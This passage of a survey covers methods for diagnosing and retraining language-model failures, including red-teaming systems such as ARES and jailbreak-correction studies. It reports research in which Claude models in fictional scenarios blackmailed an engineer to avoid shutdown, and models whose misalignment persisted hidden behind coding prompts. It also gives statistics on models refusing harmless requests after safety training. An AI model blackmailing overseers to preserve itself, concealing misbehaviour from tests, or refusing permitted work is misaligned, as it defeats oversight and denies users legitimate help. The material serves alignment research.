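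Zhang and colleagues credit A3's advantage to its adaptive hypotheses and its reweighting of the training data. The comparison changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better diagnosis. The supposedly more distant test was also the easier one, as with Phi-3.5 in Dutch.

The corrections worked much less well on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where they lowered the failure rate by just over 2% for sycophancy and 6% for needless defensiveness. Llama also lost its general abilities easily, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12% under the training settings that had suited Qwen. To prevent this, A3 devoted 85% of the training budget to replay, which left 15% for the correction. A reasonable diagnosis can therefore still lead to a disappointing score if the model can't learn enough of the correction.

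### Confirming a weakness before training on it

A developer with a deployed model may have hundreds of logged failures, and some of them will be flukes or grading errors. Pioneer Agent, an automated system from the company Fastino Labs, tests each suspected weakness before it builds any training data (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for small models with one narrow job, such as sorting customer requests.

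The system groups the failures into clusters and classifies each as fixable by training or due to something else, such as a badly written prompt or an ambiguous request. For every fixable cluster, it writes new inputs that should trigger the failure and runs them on the deployed model. If the model seems to confuse two labels, the system writes inputs on the border between them. If long inputs seem to be the problem, it lengthens short ones that the model had handled correctly until the model starts to fail. It builds the correction only after these tests, and adds the inputs that the model failed on to the training data.

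One trial used a model that sorted requests into 30 categories. It classified 84.9% of 2,999 requests correctly and failed on 453. Pioneer Agent found that the model had mislabelled 39 of the 40 failed questions about flight status, and 23 of the 26 about replacement bank cards, as questions about the time. Both kinds often began with "how long". This diagnosis links the failures by their phrasing, whereas a developer who sorted them by topic could have treated flights and bank cards as unrelated problems.

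After training on 1,254 examples, the model answered 450 of the 453 failed requests correctly. Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first percentage covers all the traffic, while the second covers only the diagnosed failures, which also supplied training examples. The retrained model got one request wrong in a sample of 198 that it had previously handled correctly. If the rest of the traffic followed the same pattern, the overall score would be about 99.5%, but that score would still cover only old requests.

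Pioneer Agent then added 17 examples to fix two of the three remaining failures. The score fell to 98.5%, so the system returned to the earlier version. The drop was about four answers out of 453, too few to be sure that the extra examples did harm. More training could not have fixed the third failure, because the benchmark had mislabelled a question about the weather as one about replacement bank cards.

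In another trial, the model had to pick out names of people, places and organisations. It marked 11,367 names that weren't there and missed 1,890 that were, so Pioneer Agent focused the new training data on passages with nothing to mark. The F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.345 to 0.810. Pioneer Agent also switched to a larger model and raised the confidence threshold for marking a name to 0.99, so the improvement can't be credited to the training data alone.

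Atreja and colleagues also ran seven simulated deployments in which up to 40% of the logged examples were corrupted, and scored the models on held-out logs. Pioneer Agent's scores rose by between 1.3 and 7 points from its first version to its best, and could not fall because it kept the old version whenever a new one did worse. Retraining on the unfiltered logs finished 43 points behind Pioneer Agent on a trivia test. The paper's abstract describes this gap as a decline, saying that the unfiltered method "degrades by up to 43 points", but that method's score fell only from 34.0% to 33.1%, and it had trailed by 39.5 points before any corrupted logs arrived.

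In a more controlled experiment on school maths problems, every method had correct answers to train on, so only the choice of examples differed. Pioneer Agent, which chose examples by diagnosis, scored 72.2% on 572 held-out problems. A model trained on the logs plus random clean examples scored 68.5%, and one trained on clean examples alone scored 71.2%. Pioneer Agent's lead over the clean-data model was about six answers, and the clean-data model did slightly better on problems with typos and other noise.

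### Searching for categories of ordinary requests

A3 and Pioneer Agent both need a known failure to start from. Abstractive red teaming looks for unreported failures by searching for categories of requests instead of single prompts. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures, while automated attacks tend to find odd prompts that no user would type. A category such as "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles" covers many realistic requests.

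To make the queries realistic, Rahn and colleagues trained two models on 1.4 million public user queries. One proposes categories and the other writes queries that fit them. A third model scores how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist", and a filter can discard queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

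The paper describes two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to propose high-scoring categories. The query writer isn't trained, so the queries stay varied and natural. The second, Query-Category Iteration, is closer to diagnosis. It takes the five queries with the worst answers so far and uses a strong language model to identify what they have in common. It then writes new queries with only some of those shared features, adds queries from random categories, and again selects the five with the worst answers. If the answers are still bad after a feature is removed, that feature probably wasn't the cause.

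Across 12 principles and seven models, the searches found failures that are hard to guess. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when asked for a list of prison survival tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku often complained about "aggressive migrants" when asked in Russian about the drawbacks of Paris. Llama-3.1-8B described AI ruling over humanity when asked to predict the distant future. Rahn and colleagues report that this was far more likely when the request was in Chinese and called for a sequential list, so no single feature explains the failure. A developer who trained only on English questions about the future could miss this combination.

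With the same budget of 102,400 queries, both methods found worse categories than random sampling in every setting Rahn and colleagues tested. The scores have no natural unit and come from the same model that guided the search, so they are better for comparing methods than for estimating how often users will meet a failure, which also depends on how many requests fall into the category. Rahn and colleagues propose using the categories to generate training data but leave this to future work, so it is unknown whether corrections built on them generalise better.

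Murray and colleagues built a similar search, called SURF, for behaviour that is fine in itself but appears in the wrong situation, such as contradicting a user who is right. To check whether the failures depended on exact wording, they took the 45 worst prompts from each search, wrote 20 variations of each and sampled 100 answers to every variation. The models typically still failed in tens of percent of cases, only slightly less often than on the original prompts. This rules out exact wording as the explanation, but doesn't show whether the topic or the form of the question caused the failures, because the variations kept the substance of the prompt.

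A companion tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data. It needs access to that data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published all its training data. TURF's explanations describe a trigger, the behaviour it sets off and the resulting violation. These explanations are more useful than a list of failing prompts because researchers can use them to predict which other prompts should fail.

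### A running catalogue of weaknesses

A diagnosis can also be added to over time. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) kept a growing catalogue of weaknesses for a model that answers questions about images and is small enough to run on a phone. They began with 13 suspected weaknesses, found partly by comparing the model with others of its size. They attributed a weakness to size if all the models shared it, and to training data if only theirs had it. If a competitor succeeded, they knew that a model of this size could learn the skill.

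A much larger model then acted as a teacher. In each probing round it looked at 21 images and wrote up to four questions about each, aimed at weaknesses in the catalogue. The small model answered, and the teacher graded the answers and revised the catalogue using the 40 latest failures. It could merge, reword or add entries, or change their severity. The teacher based the next round's questions on the revised catalogue, and most of the images came from sources on which the small model had been failing.

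The entries became more specific as the evidence grew. One of the original 13 described the model misreading prices, times and dense numerals. The revised entry added that the model reads "35%" as "39", drops percent signs and invents digits on licence plates. A developer can write training examples for those errors much more easily than for a general weakness with numbers.

The teacher added 24 new weaknesses, among them invented image content and gibberish in answer to simple sums. Half were in the catalogue by round 41 and all by round 51. Over the next 178 rounds, another 10,872 graded questions produced no new entries. All 300 rounds probed the same version of the model, with no retraining in between, so this levelling-off doesn't mean that repeated corrections had run out of failures to fix. The catalogue may also be incomplete, since Hashmi and colleagues note that the teacher can't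 record failures it can't detect. They also write that the evidence did not support one of the original entries, on geometry and multi-step maths. But the teacher never asked questions aimed at it, so this suspected weakness remains untested.

Hashmi and colleagues grouped the catalogue into six sets of training data and trained a specialist model on each. For comparison, they trained other specialists on the same amount of random data. After a single round of retraining, the best specialist trained on diagnosed data scored 72.5 on reading documents, up from 70.9 and about two points above the best specialist trained on random data, which scored 70.3. In the other three areas, the diagnosed data left the model within 0.2 points of where it started.

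### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

Retraining tests the diagnosis. If the failure returns in another form, the diagnosis may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on a sycophancy dataset that other researchers had published. The model became more sycophantic on A3's validation and out-of-distribution queries and did worse on an external sycophancy benchmark. They conclude that A3's data is more comprehensive. This probably happened because the older data captured a different kind of sycophancy from the one they were testing. But they reused the training settings that had worked best for A3's data, which may have put the older data at a disadvantage.

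Another sign is that the model's responses to similar but harmless inputs change too. When Pioneer Agent trained a spam filter, it added examples of spam to catch more of it, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. The filter had learned to label messages as spam more often, but it needed to learn how to distinguish spam from legitimate messages. Pioneer Agent then added legitimate messages that looked like spam, and had to go back and forth between the two kinds of correction several times.

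Side effects don't always mean the diagnosis was wrong, though. Before VisionPsy-Nano's last training stage, the share of long answers in which the model got stuck repeating itself had risen from 4 to 17 in 395, even though repetition was one of the original 13 suspicions. The increase built up over several training stages, some of them before the diagnosis, and didn't show up in any of the 17 accuracy benchmarks. A correction aimed at repetition later brought the share down to 1 in 395.

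To tell a wrong diagnosis from a weak correction, the developer can rerun the prompts that originally distinguished the diagnoses. Suppose Haiku accepts 5+8=13 after training on true sums. If it still rejects "Is Paris the capital of France?", the problem was probably the phrasing, and more sums won't help. If it also accepts "Is 5+8=14?", it has learned to agree with any sum.

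## Choosing the correction and retraining

Suppose a developer has established that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects 5+8=13 because of how the user phrased the question. The developer still has to decide what to teach the model, whether another model in the training process also contributes to the error, how to train, and which version to start from. A bad choice on any of these can make the correction fail even if the diagnosis is right.

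### Examples, pairs and principles

The simplest correction is a set of prompts the model got wrong, each with a good answer, such as "Is 5+8=13?" with "Yes". A preference pair adds a worse answer to the same prompt, here "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect", so training can make the good answer more likely relative to the worse one. A contrast pair uses two similar prompts that need different answers, such as "Is 5+8=13?" with "Yes" and "Is 5+8=14?" with "No". The prompts differ only in whether the sum is true, so a model can't get both right by always agreeing or always objecting.

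All of these show the model what to do without explaining why. Anthropic compared training on examples with training on explanations while correcting "agentic misalignment", in which Claude models in fictional dilemmas sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure mostly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but the failure appeared when the model acted on its own with tools.

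Researchers tested corrections to Claude Sonnet 4 on three "honeypots", scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. They first generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained it on those. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, for example to be open about ethical uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The model behaved well in both datasets, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new one. Training on the best version of this data cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger version with 85 million tokens (short fragments of text) cut it to about 1%.

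These scenarios closely resembled the test, so Kutasov and colleagues also built a less similar dataset called "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data improved the honeypot results as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment.

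The advice format can't explain this success. In the last step of building the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave. Without that step the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no correction. The content of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, but the rewriting may have improved them in ways besides adding reasons.

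Anthropic's released models illustrate the risk of training on scenarios close to the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in testing. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer safety training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on the failure when the problem is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak.

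Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of reasons by keeping the example conversations fixed. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were compatible with either generalisation, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy learned.

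Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Training on documents about the principles and then on example conversations lowered the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. The advantage of adding documents may not last when examples are plentiful. With up to 80,000 examples, training on examples with reasoning did nearly as well in the second model, although both misalignment rates were by then so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish the two methods.

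They also started from five bare rules and added either the reasons for each rule or many subrules. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the reasons did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In the first Qwen model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

### When the reward model is also wrong

Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing their training transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, and the correction worked even less well. They think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these scenarios. Such a model, usually called a reward model, learns from human preferences and then scores the language model's answers during training. If it gives harmful answers high scores, correcting only the language model doesn't fix the source of the failure.

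*ARES*, a system from Liang, Ma and colleagues at Amazon and Stony Brook University, looks for failures in both models and repairs both.

1. An attacking model, the "Safety Mentor", combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request. In one example, a supposed forensics expert wants instructions for faking a video of someone speaking, as a courtroom demonstration. The Mentor also writes a harmful answer and a safe one.
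2. The language model answers the request, and a judge model rates the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 5. The reward model separately scores the Mentor's two answers.
3. ARES sorts the failures by which model went wrong, as in the table below.
4. Personas, tactics and other components that produced failures become more likely in later requests.

| Type | Language model | Reward model | What ARES repairs |
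|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers safely | Scores harmful content highly | Reward model |
| B | Answers harmfully | Scores harmful content low | Language model |
| C | Answers harmfully | Scores harmful content highly | Both |

ARES repairs the reward model first and then uses it to train the language model. The order matters because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives the video-faking instructions a score of 8 and a polite refusal a 3, training with it would teach the language model to provide the instructions. The developer could use supervised fine-tuning to teach the language model to refuse, but the next round of reinforcement learning would push it back towards the harmful answer.

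Liang and colleagues tested ARES on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model they had first trained to be helpful. ARES used 4,000 samples of its own. For comparison, they put the same starting model through the two-stage repair using a general safety dataset of about 10,800 preference pairs.

| Test | Before | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
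| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |

ARES closed 80% of the headroom on HarmBench and 86% on StrongReject. Other researchers wrote both benchmarks, so the correction generalised beyond ARES's own attacks. The share of comparisons the reward model judged correctly rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on a set of adversarial requests, but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless prompts.

These scores don't separate the benefit of repairing the reward model from the benefit of ARES's attack data. Liang and colleagues also tried repairing only the language model, using 3,000 ARES prompts and the original reward model. The resulting model scored 86% on HarmBench, compared with 95% for the full repair, which had a third more data. The extra data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the full repair reached 91% with only 2,000 samples. Running both versions on the same data would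 show how much repairing the reward model adds.

When Liang and colleagues ran the search again on the repaired model, the share of attempts that found a vulnerability fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This test is fairly close to what the model was repaired on, since ARES builds its attacks from a fixed list of components and covers only single messages. They argue that removing the remaining failures would make the model refuse far too much, but they did not test this with a second repair.

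### How far the model should move

Training methods differ in how far they tend to move a model from its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers that somebody else may have written, which can be very unlike its own. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and training makes the better ones more likely. This usually keeps the model closer to its old behaviour, but reinforcement learning can't reward a good answer that the model never gives.

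Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, reinforcement learning then maximises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log [ *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*) ].

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *p* is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The number β controls how strongly the formula penalises drift from the original model. If the original gives an answer 2% of the time and the new model gives it 20% of the time, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

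DPO, which trains on preference pairs, includes the same comparison in its loss. For a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻, it minimises

−log σ( β × [ log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*)/*p*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)/*p*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ] ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the new model favours the better answer more strongly than the original did.

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that drift, measured as KL divergence only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an *R*² of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning that drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. A developer can therefore compare candidate corrections by their drift before running a full set of tests.

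*RL's Razor* also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, because it tends to find solutions to a new task that are close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference, although theory might suggest the opposite. Supervised training penalises a model for giving too little probability to any target answer, which ought to keep its behaviour broad. In a simplified mathematical model, supervised training did protect old behaviour when the starting distribution had a single peak. Reinforcement learning forgot less when the distribution had several peaks, which is probably more like a language model.

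Another common way to limit the change is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The developer freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapters make training cheaper and are easy to remove, but training so few numbers can still have large effects on behaviour.

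### Where to start the next round

Each round produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the corrected model's weights. In the next round, the developer can continue training from this checkpoint or, as in *Programming with Data*, go back to the original model and train it on all the corrections together. Continuing takes less compute because the developer trains only on the new correction, but this later training can erase what the model learned earlier.

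Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured this with low-rank adapters in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained two models to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another, in all six possible orders. These tasks were harmless and none was a correction, so the experiment shows how later training affects existing safety behaviour. Mistral-7B's attack success rate on direct harmful requests started at 52.1% and ended between 57.9% and 76.2%. Llama-3-8B's started at 5.8% and ended between 19.6% and 52.1%.

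The damage from training on a task depended on which tasks came before it. Training on science questions raised Llama's attack success rate by about 5 points when it came first, but by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where it came last. A developer who tests a round of training only on the original model could therefore underestimate the damage it would do later in a sequence.

Corrections can fade in the same way. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used DPO to train a Llama model first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, or in the reverse order. They measured gains by how much more strongly the trained model favoured the better answers than the original model did. Harmlessness training removed 68.8% of the gain in helpfulness, while helpfulness training removed only 23.6% of the gain in harmlessness. On another dataset with a much stronger harmlessness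 signal, later helpfulness training increased the gain in harmlessness. The two objectives rarely pushed the weights in opposite directions, so direct conflict doesn't explain the forgetting.

In these experiments, the *p*₀ in the DPO loss was the model from the end of the previous stage. The loss therefore limited drift within each stage but not total drift from the original model. Ten rounds of acceptable drift could together produce a very different model. Bhandari and colleagues avoided this problem in their measurements by always comparing with the original.

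In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained the model to write shorter, plainer answers, then stacked a safety correction and a disclosure correction on top, in both orders. The safety correction taught the model not to guess when a question about social groups lacks the necessary information. The disclosure correction taught it to include warnings for investors, such as that they may lose money.

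| Test | Safety, then disclosure | Disclosure, then safety |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to guess on unanswerable questions | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Required investor warnings detected | 95.6% | 89.3% |

Both corrections survived in both orders, but each did better when it came last. Han trained each order only once and doesn't claim that the order caused the difference. But the gap is probably more than random variation. The share of unanswerable questions that received a stereotyped answer differed by 4.8 points between the orders, and by less than 2 points when Han repeated the safety training with other random seeds. The disclosure figures are less certain because the testing software didn't verify which model it was querying.

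### Replay and rollback

Replay is one way to reduce forgetting. The developers of Jupiter-N, a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, replayed some of Nemotron's original training data alongside examples that the unmodified model had generated. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) points out that a developer can aim generated examples at particular abilities, such as following instructions. Developers who don't have the original data can also use generated examples. However, replay takes up space in the training set, and in A3's correction of Llama-3.1-8B it left little for the correction itself.

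Replayed prompts can train the model on chosen answers or make it imitate the original model, and the results are very different. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested both by adding 500 replay examples to the 5,000 examples of each task. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss was

*L* = *L*(task) + *a* × *L*(answers) + *b* × *D*.

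*L*(task) is the ordinary supervised loss on the new task, and *L*(answers) is the same loss on the replayed answers. *D* is the average squared difference between the raw scores that the new and original models give to each possible next token in the replay examples. Setting *a* or *b* to 0 turns off the corresponding kind of replay, and setting it to 1 turns it on. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench that the model refused.

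| Version | Mistral: attacks succeeded | Mistral: refused | Llama: attacks succeeded | Llama: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With chosen answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With imitation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Imitating the original preserves its faults along with its strengths. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Retraining on the chosen answers made Mistral much safer than the original, but it also refused five times as many harmless requests. All the retrained versions scored similarly on the three tasks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these differences.

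Measurements inside the models could not replace tests of their behaviour. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. In Mistral, imitation left this direction almost unchanged while training on the chosen answers rotated it considerably, yet the model trained on the chosen answers was far safer. Training on the tasks alone also rotated the direction, but it made the model less safe.

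Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is the better choice when the developer knows which round of training introduced the failure. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) started with models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and then trained them on ordinary, well-behaved conversations. The models did better on standard tests as they received more of this data, but even after the largest amount they were still misaligned when the system prompt concerned coding. The later training hid the failure from the standard tests without removing it. A checkpoint from before the insecure code would not have this problem, although rolling back discards anything useful the model has learned since.

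Retraining the original model on all the corrections together avoids order effects and gradual drift between rounds. However, the developer has to keep all the data, each round takes more compute than the last, and corrections can still conflict within one dataset. Neither Han nor Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared their sequences with a single training run on all the data, so their results are a reason to be careful about stacking corrections but don't show that combining them works better.

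### Checking for regressions and choosing a mix

A regression check runs the same tests on the original model, the previous version and the new candidate. Comparing the candidate with the previous version shows what the latest round changed, and comparing it with the original shows losses that have built up over several rounds. The tests should cover every earlier correction, harmless requests, general abilities and behaviour that the correction never mentioned. For example, Han's training for shorter answers reduced the share of required investor warnings by about 22 percentage points. When Han asked the original and retrained models for answers of the same length, the difference was at most about 5 points, so most of the loss could come from the answers being shorter.

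Averages can also hide regressions. Bhandari and colleagues found that some answer pairs improved while others got worse, even where the overall score barely moved. Counting items that went from pass to fail separately from those that went from fail to pass helps reveal these regressions.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared the mix of 70% harmful and 30% harmless requests with an even mix, using both kinds of replay on Mistral and again 500 examples. The table averages the results from the two task orders they tested.

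| Test | Original | 70:30 mix | 50:50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeded, HarmBench | 52.1% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | 13.0% | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.8% | 17.6% | 16.4% |

If users send 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones like those in OR-Bench, the even mix produces about 3.4 more harmful answers and 12.7 fewer needless refusals. It is the better choice only if a harmful answer is less than about four times as bad as a needless refusal. With ten harmless requests for every harmful one, the threshold rises to about 38 times.

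If the harmless requests are more like those in XSTest, the even mix prevents only 1.2 refusals per 100. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, that mix is better only if a needless refusal is almost three times as bad as a harmful answer. The choice of mix depends heavily on which benchmark is more like real use, so the developer should compare both benchmarks with a sample of real requests before choosing.

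The estimates are also rough. The even mix led to 13 more harmful answers out of 240 in one task order, but only 3 more in the other. With equal numbers of harmful and OR-Bench requests, this difference moves the threshold from about 2 to about 12.

The developer may also have set a limit in advance, such as no more than 10 extra points of over-refusal on either benchmark. Both mixes exceed that limit, so the developer should reject both, however large the safety gain. The next candidate could include more harmless requests, or harmless requests that look more like harmful ones. In ARES, removing a dataset designed to prevent over-refusal raised refusals on XSTest from 10% to 19% and improved safety on StrongReject by only 2 points. ARES used a different model, so the developer would have to try similar data on Mistral. They would compare the new mixes on the validation set and run the final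 test only on the best one.

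## How far a single correction reaches

An average score on a held-out test can hide how far a correction reaches, because some test prompts may closely resemble the training examples while others barely do.

### A game between an evaluator and a trainer

*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes correction as a game played in rounds. An evaluator sends harmful prompts to a model, and the trainer adds them to the training data and retrains the model before the next batch. Both players make new prompts only by transforming ones they already have, for instance by rephrasing a request or asking for the answer as a tutorial.

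The game treats each prompt as a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together. It assumes that training on one prompt corrects the model's answers to that prompt and to every other prompt within a distance ε, the "generalisation range". The miss ratio is the share of the evaluator's new prompts that lie farther than ε from every prompt already trained on, measured before the trainer learns from the new ones. The evaluator wins if the miss ratio stays above a set level for a set number of rounds.

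Wang and colleagues work out the mathematics only for a very simple case, in which the prompts lie on a circle with a circumference of 1. Each round, the evaluator sends the prompt that lies 1/*p* further round the circle, so it has *p* different prompts. The trainer can copy stored prompts and move the copies by multiples of 1/*q*. The outcome depends on a threshold for ε:

threshold = gcd(*p*, *q*) / (*p* × *q*),

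where gcd is the greatest common divisor. This is the smallest distance, other than zero, between any of the evaluator's prompts and any copy the trainer can make. If ε is below the threshold, a copy helps only when it lands exactly on one of the evaluator's prompts.

Suppose *p* is 5 and *q* is 3. The evaluator's prompts lie at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the threshold is 1/15, or about 0.067. The trainer can copy the first prompt and move the copy by a third, to 0.333, which is 0.067 short of the prompt at 0.4. With a generalisation range of 0.05, the copies are too far from the other prompts to help, so the evaluator finds a new failure in each of the first five rounds, until it has used all its prompts. With a range of 0.08, the copies cover neighbouring prompts, and the trainer can deal with all five after three rounds.

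Below the threshold, every new prompt succeeds for *p* / gcd(*p*, *q*) rounds. If *p* and *q* have no common factor, this is *p* rounds, so the miss ratio stays at 100% for a number of rounds that grows linearly with the number of prompts. Small differences between the players can matter a lot. With a range of 0.0001 and *p* = 100, the evaluator succeeds for 100 rounds if *q* is 99 but for only one if *q* is 100, because the trainer's steps then match the evaluator's exactly.

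The model would pass every retest on earlier prompts even while the evaluator is winning, so developers can't use those retests to tell who is ahead. They also can't apply the threshold directly, because real prompts don't lie on a circle, a real attacker needn't move in equal steps, and the effect of training may fade gradually instead of stopping at a fixed distance.

### Refusals near and far from the training prompts

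Wang and colleagues also tested whether real corrections are local. They took 47 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, and trained small adapters on them for three models. Each model trained on 1,600 examples, so it saw every prompt about 34 times. They then sampled ten answers to each of 2,999 other jailbreak prompts and used a judge model to identify refusals. They also measured how far each test prompt was from the nearest training prompt in the original model's internal representations.

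| Model | Original, all prompts | Corrected, all prompts | Corrected, near | Corrected, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% refused | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% refused | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% refused | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

The last two columns give the values at the two ends of a fitted curve, which is level near the training prompts, falls, and then levels off again. In all three models, refusals became less common as prompts got further from the training prompts. This decline doesn't show in the averages because about 87% of the test prompts were chosen for being close to the training prompts, and only 384 were drawn at random.

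On distant prompts, the corrected Llama refused less often than the original model did on average, so the correction may have had no effect there. The corrected Mistral refused far more often than the original Mistral did on average, which suggests that some of the benefit reached distant prompts. These comparisons are rough because the curves show refusal rates only after training, and the original models' rates may also have varied with distance.

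The size of the decline also depends on how the researchers measured distance. The table uses the measure with the strongest results. With another measure, based on the model's representation of the last token, the far values rise to 49% for Llama, 68% for Mistral and 46% for Qwen. A third measure gave only weak evidence of a trend in Mistral. Even so, the direction of the trend was clear in 17 of the 18 results across the three measures and two adapter sizes. Wang and colleagues used only one random seed, so they can't say how much the curves would vary if they repeated the training.

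### Transfer to unseen topics and attacks

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, report much broader transfer. Their dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests, labelled by topic, with 20 attack styles to produce 61,830 prompts. They used it to correct Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion.

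Each model was trained with DPO on the training prompts it had answered unsafely, with each unsafe answer paired with a safe one from another model. This gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. Training on the largest set would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

The test used only topics and attack styles that were absent from training. The topics were illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health. After training, the attack success rate was 10% to 30% lower, apparently in percentage points. Three of the four models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 pairs, while the smaller Qwen kept improving steadily.

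Some of the test data was closer to the training data than its labels suggest. The LaTeX and Python versions of attacks from the ReNeLLM family were in the training set, and the "Teacher" version was in the test set. The two sets also had similar topics, such as "bioterrorism" in training and "bioweapons" in the test. But the other test attacks came from separate families, so these overlaps probably don't explain the whole improvement.

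The judge model adds some uncertainty. It agreed with human graders on about 78% of the answers they were sure about, slightly more often than the humans agreed with one another. That is accurate enough to detect a fall of 30 points, but it gives weaker support to the claim that even the most successful attack style ended up at around 5%, because the judge's errors could be larger than that.

### Two ways to measure distance

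The two studies measure distance differently, so they don't necessarily conflict. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used human labels, while Wang and colleagues used the model's representations. A request about illegal drugs and a request about terrorism belong to different topics, but a model may represent them similarly if both ask for step-by-step instructions.

The number of training prompts also matters. Thousands of prompts cover more cases than 47, so even a prompt with a new topic and a new attack style may closely resemble one in the training set. If so, purely local generalisation could explain the transfer seen with Egida, but so could the models having learned a general rule about harmful requests.

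To tell these explanations apart, developers could sort Egida's test prompts by distance from the nearest training prompt. If generalisation is local, the remaining failures should be concentrated among the distant prompts. If the models learned a general rule, distance should matter much less.

Reporting only averages would make the two studies look similar. The Llama correction based on 47 prompts raised refusals by 51 points on unseen prompts, which most readers would call strong transfer. Only a breakdown by distance shows the low refusal rate on distant prompts.

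Egida's results vary more between attack styles than between topics. This fits the earlier result for Phi-3.5, whose refusals carried over from English to Dutch but not to role-play. A developer who can use only a few held-out sets should therefore probably hold out some attack styles as well as some topics.

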